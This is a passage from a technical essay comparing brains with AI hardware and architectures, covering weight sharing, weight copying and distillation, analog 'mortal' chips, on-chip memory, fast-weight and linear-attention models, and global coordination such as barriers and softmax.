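Without weight sharing, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on the easy task and 17 on the hard one. Using sixteen shifted copies recovered a little over half of the loss on CIFAR-10. Pogodin and colleagues didn't try shifted copies on ImageNet, because using sixteen would have taken almost three months of computing.

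The sleep-like phase relies on connections between neurons in the same layer. These connections make groups of neurons in the layer below fire in a repeating pattern, so that neurons at different positions all receive the same input $\mathbf{x}$. Each neuron $i$ then compares its response $z_i$ with the group's average $\bar z$, and its weights change by

$$\Delta \mathbf{w}_i \propto -(z_i - \bar z)\,\mathbf{x} - \gamma\,(\mathbf{w}_i - \mathbf{w}_i^{\text{start}})$$

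If a neuron responds more strongly than average, its active synapses weaken, and if it responds less strongly, they strengthen. After enough different patterns, each neuron's weights are close to the group's original average. The second term, with a small $\gamma$, keeps the weights near their starting values so that noise in the inputs doesn't erase what the neurons have learned. No synapse needs access to another's weight, because neural activity carries the information.

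In a simulation of 100 neurons that received a new pattern every 150 milliseconds, the weights became nearly equal within minutes. But for the large experiments, Pogodin and colleagues skipped this process and set the weights directly to their average. With 3 × 3 filters, the method also produces nine groups of positions, each with its own shared filter, instead of one group covering the whole image. The accuracy figures therefore show that occasional, partial sharing is enough for good performance, but not that a deep network of realistic neurons could carry it out.

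The timing is also a problem if the phase is meant to happen during real sleep. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a waking day contains roughly 170,000 views. The least frequent schedule on ImageNet evened out the weights every 25,600 images, or about every two and a half hours at that rate. Even at that interval, accuracy was 9 points below the convolutional network's. Pogodin and colleagues expect slower learning to let the weights drift less between sessions, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

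The method also needs precise connections between the right neurons. The visual cortex has strong connections between neurons with similar preferences, which is some evidence for the idea, though such connections could have many other uses.

### Networks with smooth maps

Researchers have since asked whether a model of the brain should share weights exactly. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) arranged the units of each layer on a flat sheet, like a piece of cortex, and gave every unit its own weights. During training, they penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units, so the weights could vary gradually across the sheet instead of being identical everywhere.

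The resulting maps resemble those in the visual cortex of primates. In the first layer, the preferred angle of an edge changed smoothly from unit to unit. In the last layer, units that responded to faces, places or tools formed clusters. A locally connected network without the penalty developed neither pattern, so natural images alone didn't produce the maps.

These networks were less accurate than the convolutional network at recognising objects. On a test with 565 categories, the convolutional network got 43.2% right, the plain locally connected one 36.9%, and the topographic ones between 34.5% and 36.0%. A topographic network first trained without labels reached 41.0%, but it was also trained on far more heavily altered images, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

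The topographic networks better matched where on a screen people make mistakes. Lu and colleagues showed 30 people pictures of objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions and mapped how accuracy for each kind of object varied with position. The correlation between these human maps and a network's own maps was 0.10 for the convolutional network, 0.24 for the plain locally connected one and up to 0.33 for the topographic ones. The highest correlation possible, given the consistency of the human data, was about 0.87, so even the best network captured only a small part of the pattern. Still, human vision depends on position in ways that a network with identical filters everywhere has trouble reproducing.

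Separate weights also let a network learn more varied features for the parts of the image that matter most. In the topographic networks, units near the centre of the image, where the objects usually were, learned a wide variety of features, while units near the edge learned repetitive ones. When Lu and colleagues removed the quarter of the units with the most repetitive features from one version, its accuracy fell from 36% to 29%, whereas removing the quarter with the most varied features reduced it to 10%. They also estimated that, if the networks were made of neurons, the convolutional network would use more than ten times as much energy as each of the others. But the estimate counts only activity, leaving out wiring and upkeep, which take a large share of a real brain's energy.

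The penalty on differences between neighbours is a mild form of weight sharing. The training software calculates it by comparing the weights directly, but a brain would need another way to make nearby neurons alike. This may be easier than making distant neurons alike, because neighbours receive similar inputs and connect to each other.

### Eye movements and rules for growth

Brains may have partial substitutes for weight sharing. When the eyes move, the image of an object falls on different parts of the retina, so circuits at many positions can learn about it. People also point the detailed centre of their vision at one place after another, about three a second, which reuses the same well-trained synapses for each.

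The experiments suggest that training on shifted copies helps but isn't enough, and Pogodin and colleagues doubt that an animal sees many shifted views of any one scene. Shifted copies can be enough for an easier task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Geoffrey Hinton used a new learning rule to train a network without shared weights on digits, each in 25 shifted positions. It got 0.64% of the test digits wrong, about as few as a convolutional network.

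If separate filters mainly slow learning down, as in Mori and Weber's model with independent positions, then more examples can make up for the lack of sharing. Three views a second for 16 hours a day is about 63 million views a year, compared with 1.3 million training images in ImageNet. These numbers exaggerate the brain's advantage in data, because consecutive views are very similar and almost none have labels. Even so, the 17-point gap on ImageNet probably overstates what an animal loses over a lifetime of seeing.

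Genes could provide another substitute for sharing weights. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits, so it can't list separate weights for 150 trillion synapses. It has to rely on growth rules that apply in many places. In the retina, for example, cells of the same type repeat across the surface and do nearly the same job at each point, so a useful filter that evolved once can be built thousands of times.

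A shared starting point may help a lot. Pogodin and colleagues cite earlier work in which locally connected networks did well on hard tasks if they started with the weights of a trained convolutional network and then learned separately at each location. Growth rules could provide a similar starting point for basic features such as edges, which have been useful for hundreds of millions of years. They can't do this for the shapes of letters, because what a person learns from reading isn't stored in anyone's genes.

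### Copying a whole network

Copying a digital network's weights file copies everything the network has learned. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent updated weights for trillion-parameter models from 256 training GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. The receiving GPUs can run the new weights immediately and get the same results as the training GPUs, apart from small rounding differences.

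Copying weights takes fewer resources than training them, but it still takes time. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate attempts at a task while others use those attempts to improve the model, then send the improved weights back to the first group. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for these transfers. Part of the difficulty is working out where each weight goes, because the two groups often divide the model among their chips differently and may store the same table in a different order or shape. Without an exact match between the two layouts, software tends to send every machine the full model, including parts it doesn't need.

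Jiang and colleagues wrote software that finds the match automatically and plans the transfers around it. For a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the transfer time from 3.57 seconds to 0.18. Two brains have no such match, because even identical twins don't have the same neurons with the same connections. One twin's synaptic weights therefore couldn't be copied to corresponding synapses in the other.

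Copies of a network can also train on different data and then share what they learn by averaging their weights. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, describes thousands of copies doing this. Exchanging the changes between chips uses bandwidth, however, and averaging works only for copies that are still close to a common starting point. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects cats and one that detects cars, but in opposite positions. Averaging their weights gives two identical units that detect neither properly.

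### Mortal computation

Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation. Digital engineers work hard to make every chip of a given model behave identically, so that the same program or weights will run on any of them. If they gave that up, they could use cheaper chips with analog circuits that vary from one to the next. Each chip would learn weights that suit its own circuits, including faults nobody has measured. These weights would be useless on another chip, and the knowledge in them would be lost when the chip broke. Hinton thinks this may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts.

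A brain is mortal in the same sense. Its knowledge can still spread, but another brain has to learn it. For machines, Hinton proposes distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to give the same outputs as an old one, the teacher. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the teacher gives to answer $k$, and $q_k$ the student's. Training reduces

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student can have different hardware and different weights, because distillation transfers what the network does rather than the numbers inside it.

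The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are especially useful. Shown a photograph of a wolf, it might give 90% to "wolf", 9% to "husky" and almost nothing to "teapot". A plain label identifies only the correct category, which is at most 10 bits of information if there are 1,000 categories. The probabilities also show that wolves look like huskies and not like teapots, so the student learns to generalise in the same way as the teacher.

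People teaching each other convey less information, since nobody can report a probability for every possible answer. Speech is also slow. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* reports a rate of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Each syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, and speakers of languages with more information per syllable tend to talk more slowly.

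A trillion 4-bit weights contain 4 trillion bits. A single 400-gigabit network link, the kind that Licker and colleagues used, could carry them in 10 seconds. By speech, the same number of bits would take

$$\frac{4\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{39\ \text{bits/s}} \approx 1.0\times10^{11}\ \text{s} \approx 3{,}250\ \text{years}$$

of talking without a pause. The link is about 10 billion times faster.

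The factor of 10 billion overstates how much faster computers share knowledge than people do. Many of a network's weights are redundant, as pruning shows, and their low-order digits may be mostly noise. A copied file also contains everything the network has learned, including grammar and common sense, whereas a speaker can leave out whatever the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" is only a few dozen bits, but it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the town's roads.

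A child who listened to six hours of speech a day at school, 190 days a year for 13 years, would receive about 2 billion bits, or a two-thousandth of the copied file. That is enough to teach algebra and history to a brain that already understands language. But some knowledge can barely be put into words. A description of how to ride a bicycle isn't enough to let anyone ride one, while a copied robot controller works immediately on an identical robot.

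### How mortal would analog chips be?

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks Hinton exaggerates the problem. In Gwern's view, analog weights would be awkward but not impossible to copy, and a few hundred researchers could probably work out how in a few years if it ever mattered. One option is to add wires that read out the activations between groups of layers, so that a new chip can learn to match each group separately, which is much easier than learning from the final answers alone. Another is to distil the analog network into a digital one once, then use the digital version to set up any number of analog chips.

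Gwern's third option is to work out the weights by testing the chip. If engineers can switch on one input of a layer at a time and read the layer's sums, each test reveals one column of $W$. A layer with 10,000 inputs would need 10,000 tests, which would take a hundredth of a second at a microsecond each. Engineers would have to repeat the tests because of noise. The new chip would have its own quirks, so they would also have to adjust its weights until it passed the same tests.

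In a comment on their own forum post, *Hinton* (2023), the user the gears to ascension similarly suggests scanning the old chip, loading an imperfect copy into the new one, and then using distillation to correct the errors. The user also points out that most of the energy saving comes from doing arithmetic where the weights are stored, which doesn't require chips that nobody can copy. If so, engineers may never need to make their hardware fully mortal.

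Cannell largely agrees with Gwern, but expects copying weights to become harder as analog chips become more like brains. A design that packs in as many weights as possible has little room for wires used only to read them out. In a living human brain, nobody can switch on 10,000 chosen neurons one at a time while recording the currents in 10,000 others, and nobody can set the synapses of a second brain to match. Speed wouldn't be the main difficulty, since 10,000 tests at ten milliseconds each would take less than two minutes.

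## Fast memory: quick to reach and quick to change

The synapses that make a brain hard to copy also serve as its fast memory. They are quick to reach because each weight sits where the multiplication happens. Many also strengthen or weaken within milliseconds of a spike and recover over the next few seconds, which leaves a trace of recent activity. On a GPU, memory close to the arithmetic takes up scarce chip space, and memory that changes with every token creates memory traffic that the sequences in a batch can't share.

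### Speed against capacity

The fastest memory on a chip holds little data partly because its cells are large. SRAM stores a bit in a loop of transistors, usually six in all. It also has to share the silicon with the arithmetic circuits. DRAM, the kind of memory inside an HBM stack, stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor with a single transistor. DRAM cells are much smaller, and manufacturers can stack many layers of them. But reading a cell drains its charge, so the memory has to amplify each value and write it back.

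Where memory sits also affects its bandwidth. A chip can contain thousands of small SRAM blocks, each with short wires to the arithmetic next to it, and all of them can deliver data at once. Data from HBM has to enter through the edge of the chip, so, as Adiletta and colleagues point out, HBM bandwidth grows with the chip's perimeter, not its area. Their proposed design uses many small chips, which together have about 600 millimetres of edge for memory connections, compared with 60 on an H100 with the same area of silicon.

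NVIDIA now sells a chip, the Groq 3, that uses SRAM as its main memory and runs language models alongside Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA lists it with 500 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second. It can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds, while a Rubin needs 15 milliseconds to read its own (13 at the bandwidth first announced). But a Rubin holds 576 times as much memory. To fit a large model, NVIDIA joins 256 Groq chips in a rack, which gives 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin.

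The rack does 315 quadrillion operations per second and reads 40,000 terabytes per second, or about 8 operations per byte. With 8-bit weights, a batch of four tokens is enough to keep it busy, compared with 455 for Rubin.

How fast Groq chips process a single text depends on how software divides the model among them. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights fills 200 chips. If each chip holds different layers, every token has to pass through the chips in turn, which takes at least 0.67 milliseconds. One Rubin GPU takes 5.2 milliseconds per token. If the software instead splits every layer across all 200 chips, they can read their parts at the same time and finish the whole model in 3.3 microseconds. But they then have to exchange activations after each layer, which would probably take much longer than the reading.

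Cerebras, another chipmaker, avoids some of these exchanges by making a whole silicon wafer into one processor instead of cutting it into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 has an area of 46,225 square millimetres and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*. ServeTheHome reports that the newest version reads 43,000 terabytes per second. According to Gear Live, it is the same chip with its clock speed doubled, so its memory is faster but no larger. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* describes a system with three of these wafers, which together hold 132 gigabytes.

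| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM3e stack | 48 gigabytes | 1.28 | 38 milliseconds |
| HBM of one Rubin | 288 gigabytes | 19.2 | 15 milliseconds |
| Small HBM stack proposed by Adiletta and colleagues | 0.77 gigabytes | 0.256 | 3 milliseconds |
| SRAM of one Groq 3 | 0.5 gigabytes | 150 | 3.3 microseconds |
| SRAM of one Cerebras wafer | 44 gigabytes | 43,000 | 1 microsecond |
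| Synapses of the human cortex, at 4 bits each | 75,000 gigabytes | 7,500 | 10 milliseconds |

The table has a large gap between milliseconds and microseconds, which Adiletta and colleagues describe as a choice between two kinds of waste. A designer who needs more bandwidth from HBM has to buy more stacks, which also add capacity the model may not need. Generating a token every millisecond from HBM3e, for example, would leave about 97% of the memory empty. With SRAM, getting more capacity means buying more chips, and the bandwidth they add is hard to use once the model is split into hundreds of pieces.

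NVIDIA combines Rubin GPUs with Groq chips. The GPUs read the prompt and handle attention, because the key-value cache grows with every text and needs a lot of memory. The Groq chips run the layers between the attention steps, where the weights stay the same size. Activations have to cross between the two kinds of chip for each layer. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported 3,400 tokens per second from a model with 31 billion weights and contexts of 100,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that a future Cerebras wafer will include stacked DRAM, which suggests that Cerebras also needs more capacity.

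The last row of the table is calculated as if each synapse in the cortex could deliver its weight once every ten milliseconds. At that rate, the cortex would have less than a fifth of a Groq rack's bandwidth, but it holds nearly 600 times as many weights. Each synapse is slow, but the brain has a great many of them, packed in three dimensions. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has close to a billion synapses. Storing that many 4-bit weights would take about 500 square millimetres of Cerebras' wafer.

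### Synapses that remember for a few seconds

An axon's ending has a limited supply of transmitter ready for release. If each spike uses 40% of what is left, a second spike a few milliseconds later releases only 60% as much as the first, and a third only 36%. The supply recovers over a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. At other synapses the opposite effect is stronger. Calcium left over from one spike makes the next one release more transmitter, so a burst of spikes strengthens the connection for a while. Neuroscientists call both effects short-term plasticity.

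Short-term plasticity gives the brain a memory of recent activity with no extra wiring. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* lists it, along with the continuing activity of recurrent circuits, among the ways brains keep track of time and recent sensations. Short-term plasticity may also save energy. Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed in 2008 that working memory relies partly on strengthened synapses, so the neurons involved need to fire only occasionally to refresh them.

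This kind of memory can record that a neuron was recently active, but not that a new face goes with a new name. The synaptic changes depend mainly on the sending cell's spikes, so they affect that cell's outgoing synapses in much the same way whatever the receiving cells are doing. To store an association, a synapse has to respond to activity in both the sending and receiving cells.

### Fast weights and the key-value cache

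Artificial networks can store such pairs in fast weights, which change while the network processes an input. Call the two patterns of activity the key $k$ and the value $v$. The network keeps a table of fast weights $S$, called its state, and for each token it adds a new pair:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is the $i$-th number in the value times the $j$-th number in the key. To recall a value, the network multiplies the state by a query $q_t$, which gives the output $o_t = S_t q_t$.

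Suppose the key (1, 0) goes with the value (3, 5), and the key (0, 1) with (2, −1). The state is then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 5), as it should. Now add a third pair, with key (0.6, 0.8) and value (10, 0). The same query returns (9, 5), because the new key overlaps with the old one.

This update, known in psychology and neuroscience as Hebb's rule, would suit a brain well. Each weight changes by the product of the activity on the two sides of one connection, and a synapse is in contact with both sides. The synapse could therefore change itself in place, without anything reading or rewriting the rest of the table.

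Transformers store the same keys and values but never add them together. They keep every pair in the key-value cache and compare the query with all the keys each time:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $i$. It grows with $k_i \cdot q_t$, the match between key and query, and the softmax function makes the shares add up to one. Without softmax, $a_{ti}$ is just $k_i \cdot q_t$, and the sum equals $S_t q_t$. A fast-weight layer is therefore a simplified form of attention, usually called linear attention, that combines past keys and values into $S_t$ before applying the query.

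Transformers divide attention among many heads, each with its own keys and values. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, a head's cache grows by 256 numbers per token, while the state of a fast-weight head stays at 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. The two are the same size at 64 tokens, and after 100,000 tokens the cache has 25.6 million numbers, over 1,500 times as many as the state.

In practice, the text must be longer before the state uses less memory or traffic than the cache. Software typically stores the state in 32-bit numbers and the cache in 16-bit ones, and *KVBuffer* (Zou and Zhong, 2026) assumes the same in its calculations. At these precisions, the two take up equal space at 128 tokens. For each new token, the GPU reads the whole state and writes it back, whereas it only reads the old part of the cache. By the paper's formulas, the memory traffic is equal at 256 tokens.

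Fast-weight models can save memory and computation on long texts. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) measured one with 1.3 billion weights on a Blackwell-generation GPU, writing eight texts at once. The model used 2.87 gibibytes of memory and took 2.6 milliseconds per token at every context length tested, while a transformer's memory and computation kept growing as the context got longer.

The state pays for its small size by forgetting. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers can be completely distinct from one another, so a head that has stored more pairs than that has to mix some of them up. The delta rule reduces the damage:

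$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The network first reads the value already stored under the key, $S_{t-1}k_t$, and then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one. The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to replace. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DeltaNet, which uses this rule, with a transformer. Both had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

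| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Facts found in web pages | Facts found in PDFs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 66.6% | 27.4% | 31.5% |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 49.5% | 17.2% | 37.4% |
| DeltaNet with two attention layers | 16.55 | 71.0% | 29.8% | 43.0% |

DeltaNet predicted ordinary text as well as the transformer but was much worse at finding particular facts in a document. Replacing two of its layers with attention more than made up the difference. Many recent models mix the two kinds of layer, so their cache still grows but is smaller than a transformer's.

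### A state that no other text can use

The texts in a batch share a model's ordinary weights but not its fast weights, which record what each text contained. Lin, Sun and Sun (2026), in *DeltaLog*, calculate what this means for a model that is writing. For each token, a state of $d \times d$ 32-bit numbers needs about $4d^2$ operations, and the GPU moves $8d^2$ bytes to read it and write it back:

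$$\frac{4d^2\ \text{operations}}{8d^2\ \text{bytes}} = 0.5\ \text{operations per byte}$$

The H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, needs about 208 operations per byte moved to keep its arithmetic units busy. As with the key-value cache, a larger batch doesn't raise the workload's operations per byte.

With 512 texts and 32 heads, the states for one layer occupy one gibibyte, and the GPU moves two gibibytes for every token. Lin and colleagues found that, in a model with 35 billion weights, updating the states took 25% of the time spent generating text with 64 texts and 45% with 256. In larger batches, each fetch of the ordinary weights serves more texts, so updating the states takes up a growing share of the total time.

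Each token adds only 256 new numbers to a head's state, so rewriting all 16,384 every time is wasteful. Lin and colleagues keep recent updates in a short list and merge them into the state every few tokens. The GPU still reads the state for each token but writes it back much less often. This made complete models 5 to 20% faster. Zou and Zhong use a similar buffer. They calculate a speed-up of at most 1.67 times for heads of dimension 128, and they measured up to 1.47 times.

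Keeping the states in SRAM would avoid more of the traffic, but each text needs two mebibytes of state per layer. A Groq chip has room for only about 240 of these two-mebibyte states, enough for eight texts if the model has 30 such layers.

### Reading in chunks

When a model reads a known text, the GPU doesn't have to update the state one token at a time, as it would in an ordinary recurrent network. It can divide the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens. Stack the chunk's queries, keys and values into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ with one row per token. The outputs $O$ and the next state are then

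$$O = QS^{\top} + (QK^{\top} \odot M)\,V, \qquad S_{\text{next}} = S + V^{\top}K$$

The first part of $O$ looks up everything before the chunk. The second compares the chunk's tokens directly with each other, as attention does, and $M$ sets the comparisons with later tokens to zero. The results are the same as before apart from rounding, but a text of 4,096 tokens now takes 64 steps, and nearly all the work is in matrix products. Longer chunks mean fewer steps but more comparisons, so programmers usually choose 64 or 128 tokens.

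The delta rule is harder to divide up because what each token writes depends on what earlier tokens wrote. Yang and colleagues found that the dependence within a chunk comes down to a small triangular system of equations, which a GPU can solve from the keys alone. The solution is a table $T$ with one row and column per token. The next state is

$$S_{\text{next}} = S + (U - WS^{\top})^{\top}K, \qquad U = TV,\quad W = TK$$

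where $U - WS^{\top}$ is what the tokens write once the network has subtracted everything already stored under their keys. On an H100, DeltaNet then trained nearly as fast as a network with a simpler rule and much faster than Mamba. The advantage over the step-by-step version grew with the length of the text and the size of the heads. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) still builds on the same equations.

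Chunks help much less when a model is writing, because the next token doesn't exist yet. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) treats reading and writing as separate programming problems for a variant of DeltaNet. Reading speed depends on efficient chunked matrix products, while writing speed depends mostly on kernel launch time and the state's layout in memory.

### Fast weights that learn by gradient descent

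The state doesn't have to be a single table. In test-time training it is a small neural network $f_W$ that learns to produce each value from its key while the larger model is running. For each token, the weights move a small step in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L(f_W(k), v)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $f_W$ is a single table, a simple choice of error gives the original update, and the squared error gives the delta rule. A nonlinear network can store more, but the exact rearrangement into chunks no longer works, so the only way to process many tokens at once is to calculate the weight changes for all of them from the same earlier weights.

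Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, show why the size of these chunks matters. For $b$ tokens and an $h \times h$ table of 16-bit fast weights, the arithmetic intensity is at most

$$r = \frac{2h^2b}{2h^2 + 4hb} = \frac{b}{1 + 2b/h}$$

The tokens in a chunk act as a batch because they all use the same private weights, so larger chunks give more operations per byte. With $h$ = 1,024, a chunk of 16 tokens gives about 16 operations per byte and a chunk of 2,048 gives 410, while an H100 needs around 290 to reach its peak speed. Earlier methods updated the weights every 16 to 64 tokens and often used less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed. With chunks of 2,048 to a million tokens, Zhang and colleagues reached up to 70% on A100s, the generation before the H100.

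Large chunks work especially well for sets of pictures, which have no particular order, so treating a set as one chunk loses little. From 48 pictures of an object (196,000 tokens), the model could draw the object from new angles. It processed the pictures in 1.4 seconds, compared with 16.1 for a model with full attention, and its drawings were about as good.

Order matters in text, but the fast weights can't carry information between tokens in the same chunk. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ordinary attention over the most recent few thousand tokens. Even so, their simplest version was worse on text than a model of the same state size that updated after every token. It overtook that model only when they gave it a nonlinear state six times as large and a better way of calculating the updates. Training was no faster, at 4,300 to 5,000 tokens per second against 5,100 for DeltaNet, because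 the extra arithmetic went into a larger memory.

Later work looks for a compromise. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) tested several chunk sizes on a model with 1.7 billion weights and got the best results with 512 and 1,024 tokens. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) keeps large chunks but gives each token its own learning rate and lets the effect of earlier tokens fade, details that earlier chunked methods averaged away. Its models were about as good as others at predicting text and better at retrieving facts, though they still calculate every change from the weights at the start of the chunk. *Decision Titan* (2026) rejects very large chunks for tasks that depend on remembering the exact order of events.

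The fast weights can also grow without adding much traffic if each token uses only some of them. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) increased a shared pool from 12 small networks to 96, and training speed changed by less than 2%.

A model running on a GPU can even stop between stretches of text to revise its fast weights. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) does this in several passes after each stretch, before the model reads on. The passes take extra computation, but the wait needn't leave the GPU idle if each stretch is long enough to keep it fully occupied.

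A brain can't wait to collect a large chunk, just as it can't wait for a large batch. At three eye movements a second, collecting a chunk of 2,048 glimpses would take over 11 minutes, but synapses can change after each glimpse.

### Attention with neurons

Synapses multiply activations by weights, but attention multiplies a query by keys, which are both activations. The Transmitter calls this "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons". A GPU handles both kinds of multiplication the same way, because a tensor core can multiply any table of numbers by any other.

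Neurons can multiply two signals to some extent. Some dendrites respond strongly only when two inputs arrive together, and one input can raise or lower a cell's sensitivity to another. Storing the keys, which come from earlier inputs, is harder. If a brain kept the 25.6 million numbers in a single head's cache as ongoing activity, with one neuron per number, it would need around 280 cubic millimetres of tissue at the density of mouse cortex, and those neurons would have to fire continuously.

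The obvious solution is to store past activations as weights, using Hebbian synapses that change quickly in response to activity in both of the neurons they connect. The query would then be an ordinary input. This gives linear attention, which has limited capacity. Experiments on slices of rodent brain have found brief Hebbian strengthening, but it is less well established than ordinary short-term plasticity.

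In 2024, Ian Ellwood proposed a version in which the comparison itself happens at the synapse. Keys arrive as patterns of spikes along different axons, and the receiving neuron's own spikes represent the query. When an axon's pattern matches the neuron's, the synapse between them briefly becomes much stronger, letting that axon control what the neuron does next. A neuron could compare its query with hundreds of keys at once, but the scheme depends on precise spike timing and a very large, very fast change in synaptic strength.

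Another proposal, published by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield in 2020, gives each memory its own neuron. The neuron's incoming synapses store the key, and its outgoing synapses can store the value. A query excites all the memory neurons at once, each in proportion to how well its key matches the query. The neurons then compete, and the winners reproduce their stored values. With the right form of competition, this is the same calculation as a transformer's attention.

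A hundred thousand memory neurons would fit in little more than a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so the brain has room for them, but it would have to write each new key into a fresh neuron's synapses within moments. The hippocampus, which people need to remember events, may be able to do something like this. In mice, one strong burst of activity can make a hippocampal neuron start to respond to a particular place after the mouse has run past it only once.

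Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Krotov suggested in 2023 that astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, could supply the sum that softmax needs. One astrocyte can touch a great many synapses, so it could gather signals from all of them and adjust their strengths together. But astrocytes respond over seconds, which may be too slow for following speech.

These models show that neural tissue could do something like attention, but not that it does. People's memory for language looks more like a fixed-size state than a complete cache. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to a story and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. When 80 syllables of the story came between the two sentences, they rarely noticed a change in wording alone, but they still noticed a change in meaning.

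## Keeping a whole network in step

The total that softmax needs is an example of global coordination, in which parts all over a network depend on one another. A network may need a common clock so that its parts start each step together, a sum over all its units, an exchange of detailed information among all its parts, or just one signal broadcast to every unit. These move very different amounts of information. In a network with a billion weights, an exchange can require every participant to send a billion numbers, while a broadcast sends one number in total.

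### Clocks and barriers

A GPU's circuits follow a clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls about two billion times a second. Light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle, so a shared clock can't keep two racks in step. Software instead coordinates larger groups of processors with barriers. A barrier is a point in a program that no processor may pass until all have reached it. The end of a kernel usually acts as a barrier, because the next matrix product needs the whole of $y$.

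At a barrier, every processor waits for the slowest one, and a broken processor can stop them all. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates training on clusters of this kind, with a deliberately harsh failure rate. When every failure stopped the whole run, 1.2 million chips did useful work only 27% of the time. Dropping the failed chips and continuing with the rest raised this to 58%, and dividing the cluster into eight groups that didn't wait for each other raised it to 88%. Douillard's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares the 88% with the 27%, which exaggerates the gain because conventional training could already reach 58%.

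Neurons have no synchronisation barriers, so each one can fire without waiting for other cells to finish. A central clock would work badly in tissue. At 1 to 10 metres per second, a spike takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres, so each tick would reach different places at very different times. Timing can still be precise locally. Laughlin and Sejnowski note that cortical neurons can start spikes with millisecond precision.

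A brain's rhythms are the closest thing it has to a clock. Large groups of neurons become more and less excitable together, and electrodes pick up their summed currents as waves. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe waves of 20 to 80 cycles per second, which spikes follow more or less closely depending on attention and working memory. Distant areas can also fire in synchrony, helped by feedback connections and loops through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

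A rhythm can favour some signals over others. Spikes have more effect if they arrive when the receiving cells are most excitable, so two areas whose rhythms line up may influence each other more easily, as Pascal Fries proposed in 2005. But a rhythm continues whether or not slow cells have finished, so it can't replace a barrier. It is also limited by distance, because signals take time to travel. A delay of 10 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle at 20 cycles per second and four fifths at 80, which suggests that fast rhythms are better at coordinating neighbours than distant areas. Most of the evidence is correlational, and some rhythms may be by-products of circuits in which cells excite and inhibit each other.

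### Totals over many units

Softmax turns a list of scores $s_i$ into shares that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Changing any score changes every share, so no share is final until the sum is complete. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use in some form to keep activations in a reasonable range, also depends on every value, because it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation.

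These totals take little work on a chip. A layer's 8,000 activations fit in the SRAM of one multiprocessor, which can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one total remains after 13 rounds. Normalising the activations takes a few tens of thousands of operations, compared with 128 million for multiplying them by a single 8,000-by-8,000 matrix.

The exponentials in softmax are a bigger problem than the sum. NVIDIA lists each Rubin multiprocessor as computing 64 exponentials per clock cycle in 16-bit precision, up from 16 on Blackwell. At two billion cycles per second, a multiprocessor's tensor cores can do about 78,000 4-bit operations per cycle. Attention with 128 numbers per head needs 512 operations and one exponential for each score, so at these peak speeds the exponentials would take over twice as long as the matrix products. If the matrix products used 16-bit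 arithmetic instead, the exponentials would take only about a quarter as long as the products.

A long text has too many scores to keep beside the arithmetic at once, but the GPU can handle them in blocks. For each block it keeps the largest score $m$ and the sum $\ell$ of the exponentials measured relative to it. Two blocks combine as

$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1-m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2-m}\,\ell_2$$

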